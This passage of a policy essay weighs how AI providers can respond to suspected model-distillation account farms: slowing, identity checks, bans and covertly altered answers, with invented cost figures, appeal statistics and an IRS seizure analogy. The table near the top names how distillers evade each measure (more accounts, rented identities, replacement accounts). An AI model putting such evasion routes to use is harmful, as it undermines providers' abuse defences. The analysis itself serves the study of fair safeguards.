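| Slow the account | Time | Usually | Use more accounts |
| Ask for identification | Privacy and a few minutes, or access if the check fails | Yes | Rent an identity |
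| Limit capabilities | The newest model or some features | Usually | Use weaker models or a new account |
| Ban the account | All access, and perhaps a working product | Yes | Replace the account |
| Alter answers covertly | Answers they can rely on | Often not | Test the answers and discard bad ones |

The evidence a provider needs depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that, for the list of 950 farmed and 9,990 honest accounts, slowing a farmed account prevents $50 of harm and slowing an honest one costs its owner $2. Slowing the whole list is worthwhile because it prevents $47,500 of harm and costs honest customers about $20,000. Now suppose that banning a farmed account prevents $100 of harm, but banning an honest one costs its owner $200 on average. Banning the whole list would prevent $95,000 of harm and cost honest customers almost $2 million. Banning only the accounts that also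 show a second, independent sign of farming would prevent about $90,000 of harm and cost honest customers about $20,000. These figures are invented, but a provider can make rough estimates of its own.

The same restriction can affect customers very differently. Slowing service hardly affects someone who asks a few questions in the evening, but it can make a customer-service assistant useless if it has to answer within seconds. Limiting capabilities may suit the business running that assistant better, since it can probably manage with an older model for a day. A distiller who wants the newest model would lose almost all the benefit of using the service.

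A provider can also start with mild responses and use the results as further evidence. Suppose it slows all 10,940 flagged accounts and asks their owners for identification. If 97% of the honest customers pass the check but only 20% of the farmed accounts do, about 300 honest and 760 farmed accounts remain. Staff then have roughly 1,060 accounts to review instead of 10,940, and 72% of those are farmed. They still need to review each account before banning it, because about 300 belong to honest customers who could not or would not show identification. Another 190 farmed accounts would pass the check, and the provider would need later evidence to catch them.

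Slowing an account before sending a warning also solves the problem that led IRS agents to seize money before asking questions. A distiller who is warned can use up the account's allowance within minutes, unless the provider has already slowed it. An immediate ban is reasonable when the evidence is very strong, such as when an account joins a known distillation campaign.

### Altering answers in secret

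In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that AI companies "subtly alter" answers to suspected distillers so that distillation benefits them less. This has an advantage over a ban, after which a distiller can move to other accounts, as Alibaba did. A distiller who doesn't notice that the answers have become worse will keep paying for them and may train a model on them.

However, professional distillers are more likely than honest customers to notice altered answers. The agencies report that the Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for evaluating answer quality, partly to detect such countermeasures. A small firm that asks for accounting software has no such system. If a provider altered answers for everyone on the list of 10,940, it would give worse answers to 9,990 honest customers, some of whom would use them to build products or make decisions.

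These customers could not appeal, because they would not know anything had happened. Other customers who got a bad answer might also wonder whether the model had made a mistake or the company suspected them. A provider could reduce the damage by leaving out explanations that are useful for training while keeping the conclusions correct. Even then, I think it should alter answers covertly only where it already has enough evidence for a ban. For everyone else, it can withhold the same explanations openly, so an honest customer can complain.

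### Appeals, and what ban figures can hide

Appeals protect people only if they use them. Of the 252 owners in the IRS cases whose money was legally obtained, only one took her case to judgment, and she won because the government had filed too late. Many of the others presumably settled because a court case would have cost too much or because they feared prosecution. Even when the IRS later wrote to people inviting them to ask for their money back, it received only about one petition for every four letters.

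A provider can therefore have a low reversal rate even when its error rate is high. Suppose it bans all 10,940 accounts in the example. If 5% of the 9,990 honest customers appeal, and the provider accepts 40% of their appeals, it will reverse about 200 bans. It could truthfully report that it had reversed fewer than 2% of its bans, even though 91% of all the bans were wrong.

False-positive rates can be just as misleading. Anthropic's published rate is below 0.1%. If this means fewer than one ban in a thousand is wrong, it is excellent. If it means the company wrongly bans up to one honest account in a thousand, a service like the one in the example could ban 999 honest accounts along with the 950 farmed ones, and more than half of its bans would be mistakes. A provider that publishes such a rate should state what it is a percentage of. It should also have staff re-examine a random sample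 of bans, including those nobody appealed, and publish how many were wrong.

Anthropic uses identity checks partly to let flagged consumers appeal, but nobody can override the result of OpenAI's check. An honest customer who fails OpenAI's check because of a worn passport or a bad camera may therefore have no way to correct the mistake.

In 110 of the 229 interviews in the IRS cases, agents told the owner about the seizure only at the end, and in 60 they did not mention it. In 106, TIGTA found no evidence that they had explained the purpose of the interview. Owners therefore answered questions about their deposits without knowing what was at stake. An AI provider that asks a customer to explain their use should first tell them that it has restricted the account and what kind of evidence it has. It need not reveal the exact signal. A message such as "Your account appears to share a payment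 card with several others" gives a firm enough information to reply that it pays for its employees' accounts.

Someone other than the person who imposed the ban should then check the explanation, and the customer should keep some access during the review. For instance, a business could keep half of its usual allowance for a week, unless the provider had strong evidence of serious harm. An evader could exploit this by appealing every ban. For the account that makes 100 requests a day for 20 days, a week at half the allowance would add 350 requests to the original 2,000, or 17.5%. The provider could prevent most of this extra use by offering the week only to accounts open for several months before the ban.
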